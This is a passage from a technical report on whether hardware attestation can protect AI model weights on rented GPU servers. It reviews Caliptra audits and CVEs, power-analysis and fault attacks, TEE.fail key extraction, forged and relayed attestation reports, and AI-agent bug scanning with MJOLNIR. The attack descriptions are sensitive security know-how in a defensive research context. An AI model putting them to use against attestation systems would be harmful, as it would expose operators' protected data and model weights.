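The attack works only if the attacker already controls the firmware of the Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU), the second processor in subsystem mode, and the chip maker has left some memory unprotected. The Caliptra project rated the severity as medium. The Caliptra chips that companies have publicly identified use version 1.x, so the project may have found the bug before anyone manufactured a chip with it.

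### The 2023 audit

NCC Group audited Caliptra 0.9 about four months before the release of version 1.0. Its full report, *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), lists 26 findings from 30 person-days of work. None were critical, two were high-risk, and half were informational.

One of the high-risk findings was in the ROM. A malicious component elsewhere in the chip could interfere with a shared hashing circuit, so that the ROM verified a clean firmware image and then ran a malicious one. The other was in the service that signs messages for the rest of the chip. A request could change the key used for another component's signatures, so a verifier might receive a certificate that didn't match the signature. By 13 October 2023 the Caliptra team had fixed everything except one informational finding, whose risk it accepted.

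The ROM finding closely resembles the 2026 bug, since in both cases the ROM checks one image and the chip runs another. Fixing the first did not prevent the second, which is in subsystem mode, a feature added in Caliptra 2.0, after the audit.

Kisliakov and colleagues praised the choice of Rust and found only one memory-corruption bug, which had low impact. But the firmware contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks, in which the Rust compiler relaxes its memory checks, and the auditors didn't have time to review them all.

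### AI agents search three open projects

In November 2026, MacDonald and colleagues reported on MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents that searches root-of-trust code for security bugs. They ran it on parts of Caliptra, on OpenPRoT's server firmware, and on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip that ships in Chromebooks. Together these contain about 72,000 lines of code. Four of the five authors did the work while at Google, one of Caliptra's founders.

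Ordinary bug-finding tools often look for crashes, but many root-of-trust bugs let a component do something it isn't allowed to do without causing a crash. The code also contains deliberate repetition to resist physical attacks, and this repetition looks like a mistake to anyone who doesn't know its purpose. MJOLNIR therefore gives its agents a summary, at most 90 lines long, of each project's threat model.

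One agent surveys the project and answers questions from the others, which each examine a single file. A reviewer agent then tries to dismiss every reported bug. For each bug it cannot dismiss, another agent writes a test that demonstrates the bug in the project's own test environment. A final review rejects tests that altered or replaced the code in question.

Human maintainers of the three projects confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs.

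| Code searched | Scans | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's runtime firmware | 9 (three with each of three AI models) | 37 |
| Caliptra's MCU ROM and communication code | 1 | 9 |
| Caliptra's signing service for other components | 1 | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first replaceable boot stage | 1 | 3 |
| OpenTitan's top-level circuit design | 1 | 5 |
| OpenPRoT's services | 1 | 10 |

The five findings in OpenTitan's circuits matter most for premise 2, because no update can change a circuit in a finished chip. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details of all new findings until the projects fix them.

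The 64 findings represent fewer than 64 separate bugs, because the 37 in Caliptra's runtime firmware include repeats from different scans. MacDonald and colleagues estimated the number of distinct issues each model reported by treating nearby findings in the same file as one. By that count, the 24 confirmed findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash cover 16 issues. Gemini 4 Argon's 10 findings and Claude Sonnet 5.5's 3 can add at most 11 more, since two of Sonnet's match issues that Flash reported. The 37 findings therefore represent between 16 and 27 issues, and the 64 represent between 43 and 54.

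The maintainers also often disagreed about what counts as a security bug. At least two of them judged each of 56 findings on the runtime firmware, some of which came from simpler systems tested for comparison. They agreed 51% of the time, about what chance would produce. One reviewer gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself and rejected 32 of the 56, while the main reviewer rejected 15. The researchers settled the 26 disputes by rereading the code and accepted 20 of the findings.

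This disagreement reflects the study's broad definition of a bug. The study counted any missing safeguard that the threat model requires, such as erasing a secret after use, even if exploiting the gap would take a separate physical attack. The demonstrations ran on development computers, using simulated hardware or stand-ins for it, and none attacked a working chip.

Even so, the project context seems to have helped. Maintainers accepted all 24 of the findings MJOLNIR produced on Caliptra's runtime firmware using Gemini 3.8 Flash, 6 of them after a dispute. They accepted between 67% and 79% of the findings from single agents using the same model.

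### The test on 34 known bugs

To estimate how many bugs the agents missed, MacDonald and colleagues scanned Caliptra's core firmware, including its boot ROM, as it stood in March 2026. They compared the results with 34 security bugs that the maintainers fixed from April onward. The fixes came after the published training cutoffs of both Gemini models, so they are unlikely to have been in the training data.

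| Kind of bug | Number | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a CVE number, used for publicly catalogued flaws | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Maintainers fixed it without a CVE number | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Missing extra protection | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best single agent found 7 bugs with Flash and 12 with Argon. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences may be due to chance. Still, a single agent with the stronger model found more bugs than the full MJOLNIR system did with the weaker one, which suggests the choice of model matters at least as much as the system around it.

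The sceptical reviewers also dismissed real bugs. With Flash, the agents initially found 18 of the 34 bugs, but the reviewers wrongly closed 8 of those, including CVE-2026-11835, the ROM bug that hides altered firmware from attestation. With Argon, the reviewers wrongly closed only 2 of 19. A maintainer who wants to find ROM bugs before manufacture may prefer a less strict filter, even if it lets through more false alarms.

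At least 11 of the 34 bugs involve code in the boot ROM. Of all 34, 15 concern missing permission checks, faulty authentication, faulty signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it. Several directly affect measurements. One Caliptra command recorded a hash supplied by the caller instead of the one Caliptra had verified. Another let unprivileged callers add entries to measurement registers. The ROM also didn't measure whether a chip was in passive or subsystem mode, so a verifier could not have seen which one it was using.

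These are the five bugs with CVE numbers, all disclosed between June and August 2026:

| CVE number | Severity | Location | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5818 | High | Runtime firmware | New MCU firmware could bypass Caliptra's check during an update |
| CVE-2026-6458 | Medium | Runtime firmware | An integrity check omitted the first part of some encrypted data |
| CVE-2026-7328 | Medium | Runtime firmware | Missing permission checks let a component disrupt Caliptra's service |
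| CVE-2026-11835 | Medium | Boot ROM | Firmware could change between checking and loading |
| CVE-2026-11836 | Low | Boot ROM and firmware | Permission to debug one chip could also unlock another |

The most severe bug undermined a main purpose of subsystem mode, which is to ensure that the MCU runs only firmware Caliptra has approved. OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) attributes it to an incorrect check of a function's result. Rust does not prevent logic errors like this. Severity ratings also apply to each bug separately, but an attacker could combine bugs. Exploiting CVE-2026-11835 requires compromised MCU firmware, which an attacker could install through a bug like CVE-2026-5818 on a chip without the fix.

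The other three are narrower. The integrity bug in OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* could let someone change the first part of the data without detection, but only when an encryption function is used in one particular way. An early prototype of MJOLNIR found the third bug. It can cause disruption, and any further effect depends on how the chip maker has integrated Caliptra, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* (2026). The debug bug works only between chips that share an unlocking authority, and the attacker needs access to that authority's signing service, according to *CVE-2026-11836* from CERT.hr, Croatia's computer emergency team.

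### Keys that leak through power use

In January 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh published the first attack that recovers secrets from Adams Bridge by measuring its power use, which requires physical access. They loaded the design onto a reprogrammable chip, recorded 10,000 signing operations, and recovered parts of the signing key with a reported success rate of 99.99%. Comparable attacks on other hardware for the same signature scheme had needed at least 66,000 recordings.

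The leak came from a circuit that multiplies secret values by known ones. Caliptra clears the circuit's registers between operations as a security measure, but this made the attack easier because the researchers knew the registers' starting contents.

The result applies to an unfinished version of Adams Bridge, which Saarinen dates to late October 2024. That version had no protection against power analysis, and its developers claimed none in the documentation. They later added masking (splitting secret values) and shuffling.

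Later evaluations of these countermeasures had mixed results. The million-recording test by Bisheh-Niasar and colleagues found no first-order leakage in the circuit's most sensitive parts. Saarinen simulated the whole signing process in version 1.0, released in May 2025, and found clear leakage with 11,000 simulated recordings. The leakage was strongest where the circuit unpacks the private key before using it.

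Both results can be correct. In the version Saarinen studied, masking covered only the multiplication and the first stage of the next calculation, so a test of those steps would miss leakage elsewhere. Saarinen cautions that leakage does not necessarily let an attacker recover the key. Adams Bridge processes many bits at once, so each recording reveals little about any one bit.

*Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026), an outside analysis from April, argues that the design has a smaller safety margin than its developers imply. It finds that shuffling allows only 64 orders in each layer of the calculation. Neither this analysis nor Saarinen's recovered a key from the protected version, but both are good reasons not to treat the million-recording test as conclusive.

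An attack on a working accelerator would face another obstacle, because power analysis needs signatures on many different messages and Caliptra's identity keys sign only a few certificates at start-up. Karabulut and Azarderakhsh suggest changing the firmware to produce different certificates, but Caliptra normally accepts only signed firmware, which limits the number of variations. The leaf key is more exposed because it signs a new nonce for every attestation request. If an attacker extracted the ML-DSA leaf key, a verifier that also requires the ECDSA signature would still reject a forged report.

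### Fault injection and Caliptra's threat model

Fault injection disturbs a chip, whereas power analysis only observes it. A brief change in the supply voltage, the clock signal or the surrounding electromagnetic field can make a processor skip an instruction or misread a value. Most attempts have no effect or crash the chip, but an attacker with physical access to the server can keep trying. A well-timed fault could make the ROM accept firmware with an invalid signature. Measured boot may still expose this if the ROM hashes the image correctly, but a fault in the measurement step could hide it.

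Software can make such faults less useful by repeating important checks, adding random delays and choosing values that are hard to confuse. OpenTitan, for example, represents true and false as the hexadecimal numbers 739 and 1d4 instead of 1 and 0. These differ in eight bits, so flipping one bit can't turn false into true.

In 2023, Caliptra's defence against fault attacks relied mainly on a counter that detects skipped functions, combined with random delays. Kisliakov and colleagues found that this protected only functions that developers had marked, all of them in the ROM, and that it did not protect values read from memory or fuses. They compared adding such protections throughout a large program to whack-a-mole. Because software defences only lower an attacker's success rate, they recommended hardware defences such as fast voltage sensors.

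Saarinen found a weakness in how Adams Bridge and the firmware verify signatures. Adams Bridge returns a value that the firmware must compare with part of the signature, but certain malformed, invalid signatures would pass that comparison alone. Caliptra's developers had added another check to the firmware in March 2025, but the hardware documentation did not mention that it was necessary. Saarinen argued that a fault during the new check might defeat it, but could not test this because the firmware was unfinished.

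The CHIPS Alliance's threat model includes many physical attacks but leaves much of the defence to chip makers:

| Threat or task | Treatment in the Caliptra specification |
|---|---|
| Malicious software elsewhere in the chip | Included |
| Faults caused from outside the package by voltage, heat or electromagnetic fields | Included, with countermeasures as a "strong recommendation" |
| Measuring power use or electromagnetic signals from outside the package | Included, with countermeasures as a "strong recommendation" |
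| Opening the package or removing layers of the chip | Excluded |
| Physical countermeasures and analogue circuits | Left to the chip maker |
| Preventing theft of secrets in the factory | Left to the manufacturer |

For the most valuable secrets, the threat model assumes that the attacker controls all replaceable code in the chip, including Caliptra's own firmware. Caliptra's physical protections are less certain. The specification lists monitoring of the chip's electrical environment as a defence for the debug settings, the version counters and the ROM's execution, but the chip maker has to supply that monitoring, so a customer can't assume that an accelerator with Caliptra resists voltage faults. This is a serious gap for a rented serving node, where the operator has physical access and plenty of time.

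### The case for open designs

The CHIPS Alliance lists consistency and transparency among Caliptra's goals, and it publishes the specification, the circuit design and the firmware. For this to be a reason to trust a Caliptra chip more than a closed one, four claims need to be true:

1. Outsiders can read the design.
2. Reading it finds faults.
3. Shipped chips contain the published design.
4. Somebody can repair the faults.

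Caliptra does well on the first claim. Karabulut, Azarderakhsh and Saarinen could test Adams Bridge from its public code, whereas Gu and colleagues had to infer much of the H100's boot process from driver code and patents. The maker of a closed design can also get capable reviews by hiring auditors or running AI agents on the code privately, and MacDonald and colleagues note that MJOLNIR works with models that run on a company's own computers. But the maker then chooses the reviewers, whereas an open design can also be reviewed by people the maker would not have hired. The maker of a closed design also decides what to publish, and customers cannot check the result.

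The audit, the academic work and MJOLNIR are good evidence for the second claim. They do not show that open designs have fewer faults than closed ones, because no comparable public count exists for NVIDIA's boot ROM or firmware. A long list of bugs may only mean that more people looked. A search also doesn't guarantee that few bugs remain, since the better Gemini model missed half of the known ones. MJOLNIR is also weak evidence that unpaid outsiders will do this work, because most of its authors were at Google.

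Attackers can use the same tools on the same public code. A MJOLNIR scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model, so price will not deter them. MacDonald and colleagues reply that attackers can already use general-purpose AI models to develop exploits, while maintainers can scan each change before releasing it. Three projects have scanned more than 800 proposed changes this way in four months. Secrecy also gives less protection than it used to, because other research systems use AI agents to analyse compiled firmware without its source code.

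This reply is convincing for firmware, which the vendor can keep correcting, but weaker for a boot ROM. Defenders have to find the ROM's bugs before manufacture, while attackers can search the same code for as long as the chip is in use, with better models each year. The jump from 10 known bugs to 17 between two Gemini models suggests how quickly a thorough search can become outdated. A chip maker should therefore scan the ROM repeatedly with the strongest models available before sending the design to the factory, rather than rely on an old audit.

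The third claim has the least support. Caliptra's licence permits changes to the design. A customer can check the published firmware by its hash, but no similar check exists for the ROM or circuits in a finished chip. Audits and the trademark make undisclosed changes riskier for a company but don't prove that none exist.

Even unmodified code can fail if the chip maker connects it badly. CVE-2026-11835 depends on unprotected memory elsewhere in the chip. The CHIPS Alliance warns chip makers to use hardware version 2.0.2 or later with the 2.0 ROM because earlier versions are incompatible. Kisliakov and colleagues consider the component that loads Caliptra's firmware in passive mode to be the real root of measurement, and the chip maker may keep that component's code secret. Caliptra reduces the amount of secret code, but the code that stays secret can still defeat the rest. Publishing the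 accelerator's own boot code and the details of its connection to Caliptra would help much more, as would independent tests of the finished chip's physical defences.

The fourth claim is true of firmware and mostly false of ROMs and circuits. Publishing a ROM bug in a chip already in use may even help attackers more than owners, which is one reason MacDonald and colleagues withhold details. But a closed ROM is just as permanent, and the chip's owners may never learn that attackers have found a flaw. Owners who know about a bug can look for a workaround in firmware, restrict physical access, or have their verifier reject the affected chips, though rejecting them takes working accelerators out of service. Before sending weights to a Caliptra-based accelerator, a company should therefore ask which ROM version it contains and, if it is 2.1.0 or 2.1.1, how the chip maker protects the memory used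 for firmware updates.

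## When a valid attestation report misleads

The key service can receive reports with valid signatures, the right nonce and matching measurements, and still send the weights to the wrong place. This can happen even if the accelerator's root of trust has no faults. Someone else may have a signing key (premise 1), the reports may come from a different machine (premise 5), or the node may have changed since it started (premise 6).

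### A signing key taken from memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik disclosed TEE.fail, a physical attack on the processors that run confidential virtual machines. They connected a device between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from the encrypted data passing through. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the server's operating system, but the operator of a rented node can do that as well as connect the device.

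| Processor tested | What the researchers extracted | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon, fifth generation | The key that certifies the machine's attestation keys | Whoever has it can sign a report about any virtual machine, real or invented |
| AMD EPYC, Zen 5 | Signing keys that a program used inside a confidential virtual machine | The program's secrets leak, but AMD's attestation key does not |

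The Intel machine had the status "UpToDate", the highest trust level, when attackers extracted its key. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attack took about 15 minutes, and a forged report with nonsensical measurements still passed verification with the same status. Intel also lists its fourth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected.

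The weakness is that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, which reveals patterns to anyone who can observe it. Intel's earlier design for PCs avoided this but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server design supports 1 TB. Intel has indicated that no microcode update can change the encryption, so Chuang and colleagues expect the attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

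Chuang and colleagues defeated NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from any GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, then ran a notebook tool and a language-model interface without any hardware protection, and both passed NVIDIA's checks. A verifier normally accepts the link between a virtual machine and its GPUs because the CPU's report shows that trusted software made it. If the CPU's report is forged, any software could have made the link, including a program that relays another machine's GPU report.

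Premise 1 therefore fails for the CPU, which lets the attacker break premise 5 for the GPU. A better root of trust in the accelerator would not have prevented the attack, because the borrowed GPU report was genuine. If the key service could encrypt the weights so that only an attested GPU could decrypt them, a forged CPU report would not be enough to expose them. On the H100, however, the driver in the virtual machine has the keys for traffic to the GPU, so whoever controls the driver can read the weights.

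### What "out of scope" leaves to the customer

Intel said in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement that the attack did not change its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It had already taken that position in *Encrypted Memory Frameworks* on WireTap and Battering RAM, two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, for the same reason. The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack in June 2025. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that NVIDIA was preparing a public statement, but NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published one.

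Intel and AMD's replies to TEE.fail were consistent with their earlier exclusion of physical attacks. But those replies don't much help a company that rents GPUs, because the operator, who has physical access, is one of the parties it wants protection from.

Since the chip makers offer no fix, customers have turned to evidence about where a processor is. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestation reports only from named CPUs in physically secure places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as combining the chip maker's root of trust with one from the data-centre operator. Intel has announced a similar feature called Platform Ownership Endorsement. According to Flashbots, certificates for a virtual machine's TPM on Google Cloud already chain to a certificate authority that Google runs.

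These schemes would expose an attacker who keeps a server at home and claims it is in a Google data centre. They rely on the operator to keep its machines physically secure, so they add little protection against a dishonest operator, although the customer at least knows which company to hold to its contract.

### Forged reports without opening the server

Two attacks from 2026 need no physical access. The first undermines AMD's defence against old firmware. AMD derives the key that signs attestation reports from a secret seed in the processor's fuses and the firmware's security version number. In simplified form, the chip gives version 10 firmware the seed hashed 245 times, and version 11 firmware the seed hashed 244 times. Nobody can reverse a hash, so an attacker who takes over version 10 cannot compute the key for version 11.

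All of this assumes the seed stays secret. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract it from EPYC Milan, the first AMD server processors with this defence. The attacker needs control of the host and the ability to rewrite the firmware in flash memory, for example through the baseboard management controller (BMC). Shen and Qin ran their own code on the chip's security processor by exploiting a boot ROM flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. They then exploited missing write protection on the fuses to get the seed. With it, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version.

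AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) says the first step is impossible on firmware release MilanPI 1.0.0.3 and later. AMD replied that the second step seemed to need no action because it depends on the first. This reasoning fails because a malicious host can install old firmware, extract the seed, and then sign reports that claim the newest version. The seed stays valid after an update, and the verifier can't tell from the report that it is forged. A company that distrusts its operator therefore has good reason to refuse EPYC Milan processors altogether.

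Premise 1 fails here too, and the fault is in the CPU's root of trust, so a better one in the accelerator would make no difference. Shen and Qin recommend protecting the fuses against writes and suggest mixing firmware measurements into the key, as DICE does. Mixing in measurements would stop one of their two extraction methods, in which modified firmware reports a falsely high version number. It would not stop the other, which recovers the seed itself, because someone with the seed could compute the key for any measurement. The change would also prevent AMD from using one key for several firmware releases with the same version number.

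The second attack, Fabricked, came from ETH Zurich. Tom's Hardware reports in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* that a malicious cloud host can use it to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and to forge its attestation reports. The attack exploits how AMD's processors set up memory routing during start-up, and it worked every time. AMD published its bulletin, *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), on 14 April. A report forged this way misleads the verifier just as one signed with a stolen key would. The ability to change memory also breaks premise 6, since the host could wait for an honest virtual machine to receive the weights and then take them. As with the first attack, the failure does not involve the accelerator's root of trust.

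### A healthy GPU answers for the node

In a relay attack, the host passes off one GPU's genuine report as another's, without stealing a key or forging a report. Suppose the operator has turned off confidential mode on one GPU, and the key service sends that node a nonce. The host forwards the nonce to a healthy GPU in another rack, which signs a valid report that the host returns as the first GPU's. The forwarding might add less than a millisecond. Premise 5 fails because the nonce shows that a genuine GPU signed the report recently, but not which machine that GPU is in.

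Comparing the GPU's identifier with a list of expected GPUs helps only if the healthy GPU is not on the list. The operator of a large fleet probably has many healthy GPUs on the list.

A stronger defence binds the report to the encrypted session that will carry the weights. If the driver has agreed session keys with the same GPU that signed the report, only that GPU can decrypt the traffic. The host can still forward the whole session to a distant GPU, which then does the work. The weights are as safe there as they would have been in the expected machine, although they may be in the wrong building or country.

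This depends on an honest driver, so the verifier also needs the CPU's report. PAL*M, by Chantasantitam and colleagues, puts the GPU's result into that report, but its threat model excludes attacks through devices on the memory bus, such as TEE.fail. If the CPU's signing key leaks, an attacker can forge a CPU report containing any GPU's result.

Accounts differ on how far the GPU enforces the link. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Gu and colleagues found that the driver and the H100 agree on keys earlier, before the GPU's main firmware starts, and that the user can choose to switch the GPU to its ready state after the checks succeed. If Gu and colleagues are right, software in the virtual machine controls that switch, and malicious software could make it without any checks.

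Binding is weaker in the rest of the server. The BMC and the switch trays produce their own signed reports, and the operator could forward requests for these reports to other trays too. The company could compare serial numbers, but it would usually have to get the list of expected ones from the operator.

The TDISP standard would let a GPU use a virtual machine's private memory directly. It would also give the virtual machine evidence about the GPU it is actually using, but a remote verifier would still depend on the CPU's report to learn about that GPU.

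Better protection for the accelerator's key or boot ROM would not stop a relay attack, because the GPU that produces the report is uncompromised. A root of trust could help if it signed the identity of the current session or virtual machine along with the measurements, so that the verifier could reject a report produced for a different one.

### Recognising a GPU by its timing

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a way to identify and locate a rented GPU without using any of its keys. The method is meant for GPUs that offer customers no attestation, but it also addresses relays.

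A small program on the GPU measures how long each group of arithmetic units takes to read from different parts of memory. Distances inside the chip affect these times, so they form a kind of fingerprint. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the times typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles. The memory layout also reveals the type of GPU. A B200 has two pieces of silicon, and reading across the gap between them takes about 30 cycles longer, while a V100 shows no such division.

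The second part uses the speed of light to limit how far away the GPU can be. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a computer at a known location gets a reply from the GPU's server in 0.79 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 158 kilometres there and back, so the server is within 79 kilometres of that computer. Measurements from several computers give overlapping circles that narrow down the area. With 168 usable measurement points, Alpay and Alpay placed a B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 false locations they tested. An earlier test on a GPU in Sofia used 30 points. Its smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and the test could not rule out Reykjavik.

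Alpay and Alpay argue that the fingerprint stops relays, because a substitute GPU elsewhere would have different timings. Their evidence is thin. Their classifier separated two GPUs with 100% accuracy, but the two were different products, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. They rely on earlier research by others for two GPUs of the same model, which is the important case in a data centre.

The two measurements may also describe different machines, because the network test times whichever machine answers at the server's address, and the GPU could be somewhere else. Hashing both results together shows that nobody changed them afterwards, but it doesn't show that they describe the same machine. The GPU also doesn't sign its timings, so a host that has recorded a genuine fingerprint might be able to send it again. Running the timing program inside an attested virtual machine would make such a replay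 harder.

A host can also refuse the test or add delay, which makes the server seem farther away, but it cannot make the signal travel faster than light. The method doesn't check firmware. Even with an accuracy of 44 kilometres, it cannot distinguish a guarded data centre from a garage in the same city, and the TEE.fail attack can be carried out in a garage. A better root of trust in the accelerator could help by answering timed challenges itself with signed replies, so that the measured distance would be to the GPU and not just to a machine on the network.

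### Changes after start-up

A start-up measurement doesn't change when an attacker exploits a bug in running code, so even a report with a new nonce will match every reference value.

This applies to the virtual machine as well as the GPU. Shen and Qin cite research in which a malicious host compromised running AMD virtual machines by sending interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. The CPU's report on the virtual machine would look the same before and after the attack.

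While an H100 is running, a hardware lock protects its firmware, and a firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and hides most of its control registers, the small storage locations that configure the chip. To see how much the firewall hides, Gu and colleagues read the whole 16 MB register area four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
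|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |
| Zero | The remainder | 99.78% |

The number of fields returning non-zero values fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. NVIDIA doesn't document what most registers do, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining non-zero fields reveal anything useful, and Gu and colleagues ask NVIDIA to explain them. The test also covered only reading, so it doesn't show which registers the host can still change.

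### Data that the host can see and alter

The virtual machine and the GPU exchange data through shared memory that the host can access. Gu and colleagues identified six routes through this memory and tested what the host could see or change on each.

| Route | What stays exposed | What a malicious host might do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Command headers and queue positions | Follow the driver's activity, and repeat, reorder or drop commands |
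| Memory transfers through the GSP | Timing | Estimate the size of a transfer |
| Reports of memory errors | A pointer that moves after each error | Notice that an error occurred |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU programs | The SEC2 processor's command queue and completion signals | Try to redirect SEC2 to other commands |
| Wiping of GPU memory | The wiping commands and completion signals | Watch the wiping and alter the completion signals |
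| CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on the GPU | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The driver commands are the clearest problem. The driver encrypts the contents of each command, so the host can't read or rewrite them, but the host can change two numbers that the driver and GPU use to determine which command comes next. Gu and colleagues conclude that this could partly undermine correct execution, though they didn't demonstrate an attack that steals weights or changes a model's answers. Commands sent through SEC2 are signed, which should stop the GPU from running altered ones.

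The unknown in the last row matters because CUDA handles the model's weights and the users' data. Gu and colleagues saw CUDA request encryption keys and expect it to encrypt this data, but they could not confirm that it protects everything it should. They used drivers from the 550 and 570 series, so newer software may behave differently. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

These gaps weaken premise 6, because a node whose firmware matches every reference value may still execute commands in an order the customer's software never requested. To close them, the driver and the GPU's firmware would need to encrypt the headers and signals as well as the contents, as Gu and colleagues recommend. A better root of trust in the accelerator would not close them.

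### Recording what the GPU executes

Runtime attestation is meant to show what a program did after it started. Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, describe a version for GPUs in *WarpGuard* (2026).

Before a program runs, WarpGuard maps every permitted jump from one block of code to another. While the program runs, it records the jumps that the GPU makes, and a verifier compares the record with the map. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, so keeping a record for each would produce far too many. WarpGuard keeps one record for each warp, a group of 32 threads that the GPU executes together, because all active threads in a warp follow the same path. WarpGuard also records which program the CPU sends to the GPU and with what settings, because an attacker could substitute another legitimate program.

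Lindenmeier and colleagues reproduced a published attack in which oversized input makes a GPU program jump to the wrong function. The program's file doesn't change, so a check at load time would miss the attack. WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump.

They measured the cost on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices, using eight AI models.

| What WarpGuard records | Slowdown across the eight models | Speed of the image classifier ResNet-50 |
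|---|---|---|
| Entry into each function | 1.9 to 6.9 times | 82.1 images per second |
| Entry into each block of code | 15.5 to 120 times | 20.5 images per second |

If a serving node slowed down by the same factors, a company would need roughly two to seven times as many GPUs just to record functions. These figures may not apply to data-centre hardware, and most of the slowdown comes from the tools that insert the recording code. Still, even the option with the smaller slowdown would be hard to justify for a service with many users.

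WarpGuard also has gaps that would matter on a serving node. It trusts the operating system, the driver and CUDA, and it doesn't monitor the GPU's own firmware. Trusting the operating system is reasonable if the customer has measured it inside a confidential virtual machine, but not if the host has since compromised that machine. WarpGuard doesn't cover programs that AI frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running, or attacks that insert new code into GPU memory. The prototype needs a person to do part of the checking. An attacker who takes over a GPU program might also corrupt the records before WarpGuard sends them.

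New hardware could help with some of this. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest that future GPUs should record jumps directly into protected memory, which could reduce the overhead and keep the attacked program from accessing the record. They also want GPUs to block the execution of code from memory that programs can write to, as CPUs do. A root of trust could sign the record of jumps, but signing it would not have prevented the attacker's jump. The weights may already have left the node when a verifier receives the record a second later.
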